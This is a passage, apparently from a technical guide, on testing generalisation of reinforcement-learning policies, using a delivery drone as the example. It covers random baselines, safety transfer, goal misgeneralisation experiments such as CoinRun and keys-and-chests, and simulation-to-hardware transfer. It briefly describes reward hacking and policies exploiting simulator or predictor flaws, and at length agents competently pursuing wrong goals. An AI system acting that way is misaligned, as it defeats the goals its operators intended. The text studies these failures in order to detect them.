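### Comparing with random play

Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that every reported generalisation gap needs a random-policy baseline. The September preprint, by one independent researcher, covers eight ProcGen games, with PPO agents trained for 8 million steps on 200 levels. For each game, Keshari tested six trained networks and a policy that pressed buttons at random on 100 unseen levels.

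He also tested each network in two ways, by sampling actions from the network's probabilities and by always taking the likeliest one. These are some of the average returns on unseen levels:

| Game | Random play | Trained network, sampled actions | Same network, likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
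| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same networks score five times as much as random play when the program samples from the policy's action probabilities, but only about half as much as random play when it always takes the likeliest action. All six runs showed this reversal. The two-door room suggests why it can happen. A policy that tries left 55% of the time escapes from every room, but a program that always takes the likeliest action goes left every time and never escapes from 40% of them. Keshari considers a repeated failing path a plausible cause but did not isolate it. He did test another explanation, that several buttons have the same effect and split the probability of a good move between them, but adding those probabilities together before choosing did not raise the scores. In FruitBot, however, taking the likeliest action did better than sampling in all six runs.

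Results on Heist show that a small gap between returns on training and unseen levels can hide poor performance. Completing a level earns 10 points, and failing earns none. With sampled actions, the trained networks completed about 29% of unseen levels, compared with 32% for random play. With the most likely action, they completed only about 5%, yet the gap was smaller, at 0.71 compared with 1.54 for sampling. Comparing only the gaps would therefore favour the version that did far worse than chance. Under a different setup with 25 million steps, the return on training levels rose to 6.94, while the return on unseen levels stayed at 3.00.

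These agents trained for less time than is standard, and Keshari says that on some games they were clearly weaker than published agents. Longer training would probably change the exact scores in the table, but it is less likely to remove the problem with the testing method. Of the 12 published ProcGen codebases he examined, 11 tested on unseen levels. All 11 sampled the actions of PPO and similar agents, and in nine of them the testing code did not explicitly specify sampling. He does not claim that any published result is wrong.

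An operator might well prefer a real drone to always take the policy's most likely action, because this makes flights more repeatable. But if engineers tested the policy by sampling its actions, their results would describe a different policy from the one the drone uses. A random policy is also too easy a baseline, since random rotor commands would crash the drone within seconds. A simple autopilot that flies towards the target and stops in front of obstacles would be a more useful comparison.

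### Whether safe behaviour transfers as well as ability

Average return on unseen levels is still a poor measure of danger. In the original CoinRun, an agent that dies and one that runs out of time both earn nothing. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted the two outcomes separately, treating running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as a catastrophe.

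"Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning" first tests agents on a grid of 25 cells with one goal and one patch of lava. Agents trained with deep Q-learning still ended up in the lava on some new grids, even after training on 1,000 of them. Averaging nine separately trained networks made this less common, as did a classifier that blocked actions it predicted would be fatal. With more than 100 training grids, however, the classifier also stopped the agent from solving some of the new ones.

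On a simplified CoinRun, combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Agents with perfect scores on a small number of training levels still had catastrophes on new levels. The researchers suspect that the delay between cause and effect made this game harder. On the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, but in CoinRun the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and it cannot change course in mid-air. Disagreement between the five agents' value estimates did help to predict a catastrophe, most clearly for agents with only ten training levels and one step ahead, when a jump has usually already begun.

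Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is harder to transfer to new tasks than the ability to do the task. Suppose a drone has to reach a target beyond a forbidden block of airspace. If the target moves half a metre to the right, a drone that ignores the block changes its course slightly, but one that avoids it may have to switch from passing it on the left to passing it on the right. Because the safe response changes more abruptly with the task, a network needs more examples to learn it.

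A Lipschitz constant measures this abruptness. It is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that produced it. Slutzky and colleagues calculate it for a linear system whose state x changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw

where u is the control signal and w an outside disturbance such as wind. A task is a set of weights, Q, that determines how much each kind of deviation costs. For every Q there is an optimal controller that ignores the worst disturbances, K_unsafe(Q), and one that does as well as possible against them, K_safe(Q). Under certain conditions, the theorem states that

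Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [ ‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ] × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖A‖ measures how much of a deviation can remain after one step without control, ‖B‖ how strongly the controls act, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly control effort is penalised. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the deviations that persist longest are those the controls affect most strongly and with the least penalty.

With ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, values from one of the researchers' experiments, the fraction is 0.243/‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe controller's constant must be at least 4.9 times the other's. If ‖A‖ is 0.35, the minimum factor is only 0.69, so the theorem no longer shows that the safe mapping is more abrupt. For these values of B and R, the conditions also require ‖A‖ to be below about 0.36, so the system has to settle quickly by itself. A drone does not settle this way, because a gust that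 pushes it a metre sideways leaves it a metre off course until the rotors correct the error. The theorem is therefore best read as proof that the effect can occur. When the researchers estimated the constants for randomly generated systems, including some that broke the conditions, the safe constant was consistently larger.

Their quadcopter experiment is closer to the delivery drone. It used a simulated 27-gram quadcopter and trained networks to imitate a teacher that flew to various target positions. One teacher ignored safety. Another avoided a set of forbidden cubes, and a third flew so as to do as well as possible against the worst push of limited strength. The error measures how far a network's actions were from those of its teacher:

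| Teacher | Error on training targets | Error on unseen targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Resists the worst push | 0.71 | 194.16 |

All three networks copied their teachers closely on familiar targets. On new targets, the networks that copied the two safe teachers made errors about six and eight times as large as the network that copied the unsafe one. There was a smaller difference in the same direction with a language model that filled in customer records.

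The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about the delivery drone. First, as the researchers acknowledge, these networks learned by imitation, whereas the drone learns from reward. Second, imitation error does not measure collisions, since a network could differ a lot from its cautious teacher and still avoid every cube, or differ slightly and hit one. Kenton and colleagues used reward and counted catastrophes, but they did not compare how well safety and ability transfer. The claim that safety always transfers less well than ability therefore remains unproven for policies like the drone's. There is still enough evidence to reject the assumption that a drone which reliably reaches new targets will also reliably avoid new obstacles, so engineers have to measure the two separately.

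### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy is to train on more varied environments, and the CoinRun results support it. If a simulator can easily generate new forests, there is little reason to reuse the same 200. Engineers can vary the physics as well as the layout, as in domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. However, Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy that can't identify its environment has to learn behaviour that works on average, which is often not the best behaviour in any particular environment.

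In the extreme case, variety among environments makes a task impossible. Suppose a drone has to lean left in half of its training environments and right in the other half, and nothing it observes distinguishes them. Training cannot make its first move better than chance. The obvious fix is to give the policy the context, for example by adding the measured wind and the parcel's weight to its inputs, so that it can learn a different response for each context. Biedenkapp favours this approach but calls the simple version, which treats the context as just another input, "no silver bullet". Some algorithms benefit from it more than others, and it can require very different training settings.

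The policy also needs information about its context once deployed. A simulator can provide the exact wind at every point in the forest, but the real drone cannot measure most of it. Some methods therefore estimate the context from the last few observations and actions. If the drone keeps drifting left after commands that should hold it still, for example, the method can infer a wind from the right. Biedenkapp cites recent work in which this approach generalised on real robots. It also provides some of the memory that, by Ghosh and colleagues' argument, a policy needs. The estimate will be wrong for a few moments after the wind changes, so a test should include those moments.

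A third approach, the curriculum, chooses training levels by difficulty, so that the agent spends less time on levels it has mastered and more on those it can nearly solve. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that curricula, like domain randomisation, need a simulator whose settings engineers can change freely. The paper describes curricula but doesn't test them, so it gives no reason to expect that they make behaviour safer. Curricula also complicate measurement, because an agent that trains mostly on hard levels will have a low average return during training, which can make the gap look small or even negative. Engineers should therefore measure both returns after training, on level sets that the curriculum did not choose.

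Usaratniwart and colleagues tested a different remedy, for cases where engineers have only a few training environments but can obtain a total score from others. An outer search tries modified reward functions, trains a PPO policy on each, and keeps the changes that raise the original reward in those other environments. On simulated robots with varied physics, plain PPO overfitted to its training environments, and the new method did much better on unseen ones. It performed about as well as domain randomisation that could train directly on both sets of environments. A reviewer would need to check the modified reward for loopholes, as with any reward. The environments that guided the search no longer count as unseen, so the researchers kept a third set for the final test.

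In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 agents on 20 CoinRun levels each, tested them on 500 other levels, and then trained a second network to predict an agent's test score from its weights. Such a network could estimate how well a new agent generalises without testing it. They report that adding this prediction to PPO's training objective improved generalisation. But an agent trained to maximise a predicted score can also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, as policies do with learned models of their environment, so it still needs to be tested in new environments.

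### What a test report must state

Whoever has to approve the drone will usually see a report and not the tests themselves. A claim that the policy "generalises" can be checked only if the report states:

- how many environments the engineers trained on, how they chose them, and whether any of them reappear in the test
- which test environments are fresh samples from the training distribution and which lie outside it, with the factor that changed in each case, such as stronger wind or denser trees
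- whether anyone used the test environments to choose between policies, settings or reward functions
- which saved version of the network they tested, whether it sampled its actions or took the likeliest, and whether the drone will do the same in use
- what context and memory the policy had, and whether the real sensors can supply the same information
- the return in both the training and the test environments, alongside the returns of random play and a simple autopilot in the same environments
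- the number of collisions, separately from harmless failures such as turning back or running out of time
- the environments in which the policy failed, and not only the average over all of them
- how many times the engineers repeated the training, how much the results varied, and which statistical tests they had chosen in advance

Kirk and colleagues also recommend combining randomly generated test environments with factors that the tester controls. Random environments differ in many ways at once, so a failure in one of them is hard to explain. Engineers could fly the drone through the same forest at several wind speeds, then hold the wind constant and add trees.

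The number of test environments matters as much as the number of flights. Suppose the policy always crashes in one forest out of every 100 because it misjudges some arrangement of trunks. If the engineers make 10,000 test flights but spread them over only 20 forests, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 contains that arrangement, in which case they would record 10,000 flights without a crash.

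## Testing which goal the policy has learned

A drone could cross thousands of unfamiliar forests without touching a tree and still take the parcel to the wrong place. Suppose it finds its target with a camera, and in every training forest the target is an orange pad in the only clearing. The reward is correct, since the drone receives it only when the parcel is on the pad. But a policy that flies to the clearing gets exactly as much reward as one that flies to the pad, so training doesn't favour the second. If a customer then puts the pad beside a hedge, the first policy could take the parcel to the nearest clearing instead, which might be a school playing field.

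This fault is called goal misgeneralisation. The policy remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the rewarded one in training. Reward hacking is different because it exploits a faulty reward, as the circling drone did to score well. A drone that delivers to the playing field scores badly under a correct reward, so checking the reward formula will not reveal the problem.

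### What counts as a wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. It defines this as an agent earning little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The definition concerns only behaviour, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes clear that the network need not contain any representation of a goal. The second paper also requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. If the drone fails because its camera can't make out a pad beside a hedge, it lacks the ability to achieve the goal, so the failure doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation.

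To measure whether an agent "acts capably", Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path: it was heading for some goal, or it was following a fixed rule without one. For scripted paths in a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a path that wandered mostly at random. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers usually watch where the agent goes instead.

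The fault requires training varied enough to produce skills that still work in the new setting, and a stand-in goal that fits the training data but differs from the intended goal in that setting. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal. It often learns the stand-in because the stand-in depends on a simpler feature or lets the agent succeed more often. Training in more varied forests improves the drone's flying but does not by itself remove the fault, because if the pad is always in a clearing, the stand-in fits the training data as well as before.

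### Why competence can make the outcome worse

An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but a competent agent can reach bad outcomes that an incompetent one never would. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not told. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot and lost much less reward.

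A clumsy drone can fall on someone, but the first test flights will probably reveal the problem. A drone with the wrong goal is harder to detect, because it avoids every tree and passes any test that counts collisions, then descends onto the playing field.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on modified video games, generally using 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and then changed one thing:

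| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102) |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

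The first game is CoinRun, which Cobbe and colleagues had used to compare training and test performance.

In the fourth game, keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless, and collecting them only delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

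The third game differs because the agent had never earned a reward for a yellow gem or a red line, so neither choice is wrong until someone decides whether colour or shape defines the target. The 89% figure excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic, PPO's value network. In CoinRun, its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. Engineers therefore can't rely on the drone's critic to predict where its policy will fly.

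### A baseline for accidental success

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a script that ignores the coin and picks at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right. The script often gets the coin because the coin often lies on the way.

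The remaining 3.63 points are unlikely to be due to chance with so many levels, but they don't necessarily show that the agent had learned to pursue the coin. The researchers suggest that it was better than the script at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also found it jumping endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

A fairer baseline keeps skill constant by testing the same policy with the target made invisible. Shah and colleagues did this in their own version of CoinRun, and the agent's reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible.

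### Why one cue wins over another

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why agents had chosen the yellow gem. Part of the reason was that the original program shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent received it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

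In a simpler maze without this flaw, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line. A computer image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, and many agents seemed to have learned to detect the target mainly through one of those two channels. Which channel they used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. Reliance on one channel explains only part of the behaviour, since an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

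Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, with only the random seed changed, exactly one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A test of the drone's goal therefore applies only to the network tested, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object with a certain colour and shape in a maze. They then trained 96 of these agents on a second target, which was sometimes the same object. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the gem result, so engineers shouldn't assume that either one dominates.

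After the second stage, the agents also kept some preference for features of their first target. If the drone first trained with white pads and later with orange ones, it might still fly towards a white tarpaulin.

### What the remedies achieve

The direct remedy is to vary the goal's position during training. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the fault. When Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last fifth of the level, the agent coped with coins anywhere. Varying the position worked less well in the maze, where the agent still relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region around the corner.

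*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on a small share of levels with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough to teach a policy to look for the cheese. Suppose these make up 1% of levels, and a perfect policy earns 1 point in every level. A policy that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while one that looks for the cheese but fails in 2% of levels of each kind averages 0.98. Training on average return therefore favours the policy with the wrong goal.

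Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy earns there. In levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the corner policy has a regret of up to 1, while the cheese policy has an average regret of 0.02. An algorithm that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore train the corner policy on the levels where it fails. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes the policy can observe which level it is in.

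They tested the idea on three grid games:

- Ordinary random sampling failed until about 10% of levels separated the true goal from the stand-in in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.
- In a game with cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares.
- The strongest method, which also edited levels and knew the best possible return in each, worked in all three games at every share above zero that they tried, down to 0.001%.

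Nobody knows the best possible return for a real delivery, so an algorithm would have to estimate it, for example from the best attempt so far. With that estimate, the same editing method did worse than random sampling in a game with keys and chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely achieved a high return by luck, so the algorithm underestimated the best possible return and calculated a low regret. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in rare levels and a simulator that can produce them.

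Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy for agents that receive no rewards in the new environment. Their algorithm, ACE, collects images from 50 of the new levels and constructs two candidate reward functions that fit the training data. A person looks at one image for each candidate and picks the right one, and the agent then trains on that reward function. This raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%, or to 65.42% when the agent pursued both candidates without human help. The algorithm is proprietary and the test covers one game, so the result is hard to check.

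For the drone, the easiest remedy is to move the pad out of the clearing in a large share of the training forests. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough here, since two of the grid games needed about five times as much.

### A test for the drone

Engineers can look for a wrong goal in the simulator, before the drone flies near anyone:

1. Write down what defines the target, such as a white cross on a pad of any colour.
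2. List everything else that accompanied the target in training, including any earlier stage of training. The program that generates the forests is a good place to start.
3. For each item, build scenes in which the target is in one place and the cue in another, and keep everything else as it was in training.
4. Record where the drone goes first: to the target, to the cue, somewhere else or into an obstacle.
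5. Repeat the flights with the target erased from the camera image, to count how often the drone reaches it by accident.

The scenes might look like this:

| Cue that accompanied the target | Test scene |
|---|---|
| Clearing | Pad beside a hedge, with an empty clearing elsewhere |
| Orange colour | Grey pad with a white cross, and a plain orange tarpaulin elsewhere |
| Far edge of the forest | Pad halfway through the forest |
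| No people nearby | Person standing beside the pad, with an empty lawn elsewhere |

Suppose the drone reaches the pad in 40 of 100 hedge scenes, and in 37 when the pad is invisible. The pad then has little or no influence on its course, and the recorded destinations should show whether it is flying to the clearing. If the figures were 97 and 37, the pad would clearly be guiding it. A drone that fails the test needs training in forests where the pad and the clearing are in different places, and then another test on new scenes.

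Separating cues one at a time can miss behaviour that depends on a combination of cues. A policy might ignore an empty clearing when the pad is orange but fly there when the pad is grey. Ten cues form 45 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times would take 4,500 simulated flights, which is practical.

Brown and Young's results suggest a way to test fewer choices between objects. They gave each object a score, such that an agent chooses an object with score a over one with score b with probability

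1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A's score is 1 point above B's and B's is 1 point above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs. That is accurate enough for deciding which pairs to test first, but the scores can't replace the flights because they get about one pair in ten wrong.

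### Cues that nobody listed

The test can reveal only the cues on the list. Someone listing cues for the yellow line would have included its colour and shape, but probably not the green channel of the image. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered that cue only because they tested many agents with lines of other colours.

A cue can also be a condition of training, such as episode length, rather than an object. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, but someone first had to suspect that episode length was the cause. The drone's training may have similar constants, such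 as a full battery at take-off, daylight or a single parcel per flight. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating every relevant kind of variation as a core difficulty.

Regret-based training helps a little, because it doesn't need a list of cues. If the simulator occasionally separates the pad from some unnoticed cue, the algorithm can pick out those forests and use them more often. Engineers can also train several policies that differ only in their random seed and look for scenes in which they fly to different places. Such a disagreement suggests that the training forests did not determine which goal a policy would learn, and the scene may show which cue is responsible. Examining the network may suggest other cues. But comparing seeds will not expose a cue that every policy has learned. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin whichever seed they started from.

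## Moving a policy from simulation to hardware

So far the delivery drone has flown only in a simulator. Its training took 20 million steps, which at 50 decisions a second would be 111 hours of real flying, with many flights ending in a crash. A simulator avoids the damage and saves time. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 drones at once to train a racing drone called Swift, and completed 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation.

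The policy then has to work on a machine it has never controlled. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference in a particular policy's return between the two:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Even with a crude simulator, the gap between a policy's performance in simulation and on hardware can be small if the policy doesn't depend on the parts the simulator gets wrong. But as with the generalisation gap, a small gap doesn't show that the policy is good, because a policy that performs equally badly in both places has a gap of zero.

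### Where simulators differ from the world

Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens of differences. These are some that matter for safety, with examples for the drone:

| Part of the simulation | Common simplification | What the drone might meet |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid objects with simple shapes | A twig that bends and catches a rotor |
| Friction | A fixed value for each surface | A wet landing pad |
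| Motors and battery | Full thrust, immediately | Late thrust, and less of it as the voltage drops |
| Sensors | Independent random errors | A GPS error that lasts for minutes |
| Wear | Parts stay as new | A chipped rotor that shakes the camera |
| People | Fixed paths or simple reactions | A child who runs towards the drone |

At 15 m/s, a timing error of 17 milliseconds is enough to use up the delivery drone's entire 0.25 m safety margin. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, and in that time the delivery drone would travel 0.6 m.

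The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the simulator gives each GPS reading an independent random error of about 1 m, a policy with memory can learn to average 100 readings, which cuts the error to about 0.1 m. If the real receiver is off by 1 m in the same direction for a whole minute, averaging that minute's readings doesn't reduce the error, and the parcel misses its half-metre target.

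Physical contact is particularly hard to simulate. Most simulators simplify it to limit the computation needed, according to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands. A drone touches very little until it lands, so these simplifications affect it much less than a robot that walks or grasps things.

### How training comes to depend on false details

Suppose the simulated drone can always brake at 10 m/s². From 15 m/s it needs 11.25 m to stop, so the fastest policy that keeps the required 0.25 m margin starts braking 11.5 m from a tree trunk. With a half-empty battery, the real drone can brake at only 9 m/s² and hits the trunk at about 4 m/s. A policy that started braking at 13 m would have been safe both in simulation and on the real drone. But braking earlier slows the flight slightly, so training removes any margin that the simulator doesn't require.

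This can happen without anyone making a large mistake or the policy finding a bizarre trick. However, Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can also score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies, as agents do with learned models.

A vision network that is more accurate in simulation can be far less accurate on real images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained networks on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's position and orientation. A network trained without varying the images misjudged the orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. When the researchers varied the lighting, materials and image noise, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

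### Measuring the real system

The first remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers send the same commands to the real machine and the simulated one, compare the movements, and adjust the simulator's parameters until the movements match. Akkaya and colleagues did this for the joints of their robot hand. They also found that no parameter values could reproduce the way some finger joints moved together, so they added tendons and pulleys to the simulation.

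Delay also needs to be measured and included in the simulator. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes a robot hand whose touch sensors reported contact late. The researchers measured the delay with cameras and added it to the simulator, so the policy trained with the delay it would face on the real hand. For legged robots, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) says that motor models based on measurements made zero-shot transfer possible, meaning the policy could run on hardware with no further training.

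However, measurements can go out of date when the hardware changes. Akkaya and colleagues took a policy that had averaged 18.8 successful block rotations in a row in earlier work and ran it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings, and it averaged 4.0. They had only ten trials, but the drop is large. A delivery drone also changes whenever someone replaces a rotor or moves the camera.

### Domain randomisation

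Engineers can't measure everything, and some quantities, such as wind, differ on every flight. Domain randomisation gives each training episode its own values. Let ξ be a list of uncertain parameters, such as wind, mass and motor delay, and let p(ξ) be the distribution from which the simulator draws them. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the policy's expected return when the parameters are ξ. This is a contextual MDP with ξ as the context. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) notes that the goal is a policy that does well on average across the sampled environments, and that researchers most often sample uniformly between two limits.

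The limits matter enormously. Akkaya and colleagues compared hand-set ranges with an automatic method that starts from a single environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves. The task was to turn a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it:

| Training | Average successes in simulation (500 trials) | Average successes on the real hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
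| Hand-set ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies were almost equally good in simulation, but one was about five times better on the robot. The researchers attribute the failure to not retuning the hand-set ranges, which they had chosen for an earlier version of the hardware.

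### Choosing a wind range for the drone

Suppose the drone can't measure the wind, and its highest safe speed among the trees is 15 m/s minus the wind speed. A safe delivery earns 10 points for each m/s of flying speed, and a crash costs 500 points. If the simulator samples winds uniformly, the best policy flies at the highest speed that is safe across the whole range:

| Winds in training | Speed learned | Time to fly 600 m | Crashes in winds above |
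|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 m/s | 12 m/s | 50 s | 3 m/s |
| 0 to 6 m/s | 9 m/s | 67 s | 6 m/s |
| 0 to 12 m/s | 3 m/s | 200 s | 12 m/s |

If winds at the site reach 6 m/s, the first policy will crash. The third policy takes three times as long as the second on every flight, even on days with no wind.

An engineer might try to avoid this by keeping the wide range but making strong winds rare. Suppose 99% of training flights have winds spread evenly between 0 and 6 m/s, and the other 1% have a wind of 12 m/s. Flying at 9 m/s then averages

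0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 500 = 84.1 points

while flying at 3 m/s averages 30. Training picks the faster policy, which crashes every time the wind reaches 12 m/s. The policy has practised in strong wind, and its average return is excellent, but it can't fly in strong wind. The crash penalty would have to exceed 5,910 points for the slower policy to win.

Training for the worst case instead of the average would again produce a speed of 3 m/s, because only the strongest wind in the range would then determine the speed. It would be better to use wind records from the site, train in winds slightly above the take-off limit, and keep the drone on the ground when the wind exceeds that limit. With training winds of up to 7 m/s and no take-offs above 6 m/s, the drone would fly at 8 m/s and cover 600 m in 75 seconds. It would still need a backup for gusts above 7 m/s in mid-flight, and the engineers should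 report crashes separately for each wind speed.

### Adapting in flight

The drone loses speed in this example because it has to choose a single speed for all winds. If it could estimate the wind from its recent drift, it could safely fly at 13 m/s in a wind of 2 m/s.

Some legged robots continuously make such estimates while they walk. Akkaya and colleagues instead gave their policy a memory and trained it under widely varied conditions. They found clear signs that it was adjusting to the particular robot hand during a trial.

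Adaptation takes time, though. If the wind jumps from 2 to 10 m/s, the safe speed falls from 13 to 5 m/s. A drone that needs one second to detect the change will travel about 13 m at an unsafe speed, far enough to reach a tree. Memory can also make transfer worse. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) warn in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that a policy with memory may specialise in the simulator's dynamics.

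### Fine-tuning with real data

The last remedy is to continue training with data from the real machine. Kaufmann and colleagues did so without letting the drone experiment in the air:

1. They trained a policy in simulation.
2. They flew it around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position.
3. They fitted one model to the errors in the drone's own estimates of its position, speed and orientation, and another to the difference between its predicted and actual acceleration.
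4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

A second round of fine-tuning made almost no difference. In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, the fine-tuned policy finished the course, but neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a conventional planner completed a single lap. The researchers concede that this comparison was not entirely fair, since only their policy had used real data. When they gave the other methods the same model of sensor errors, all improved, but none completed the track reliably.

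Training directly on hardware is harder to justify when the machine is dangerous. PPO needs a great deal of experience, and *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* lists learning from limited data and adapting in the real world among the remaining problems. Engineers also have to repeat their earlier tests, as they would after any retraining.

### What made the successes possible

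OpenAI's robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. An ordinary program worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. The hand sat in a cage where motion-capture equipment tracked its fingertips, and in most experiments the cube contained its own sensors.

The autonomous drone Swift raced three human champions on the fixed, seven-gate track it had trained on. It relied on its own camera and motion sensors during races. But its vision system depended on the surroundings looking as they had in training, and the policy had not learned to recover from a crash.

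Degrave and colleagues trained a policy to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and transferred from simulation without further training. The team had unusually good physics to build on. They also measured the delays and noise in the hardware, took their randomisation ranges from past experiments, and penalised the policy for entering conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. A conventional controller created the plasma, then handed over control. In the basic test, the average error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, against a target of 2 cm. This measures the policy's accuracy over about a second, not how often it would lose control of the plasma. Fusion researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to other problems, such as the instability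 that Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied.

More recent drones have raced without external measuring equipment. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat professional pilots in an arena with such equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the rules banned external measuring equipment and allowed only a single camera. It reached 100 km/h and knocked out three human world champions, although the official results give no finishing time for either competitor in the final. The drone's policy was a small network that controlled the motors directly. The researchers randomised every parameter of the simulated drone, many by 40% to 50%. The real drone completed its fastest lap even though the forces on it sometimes differed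 from the basic model by more than 30%.

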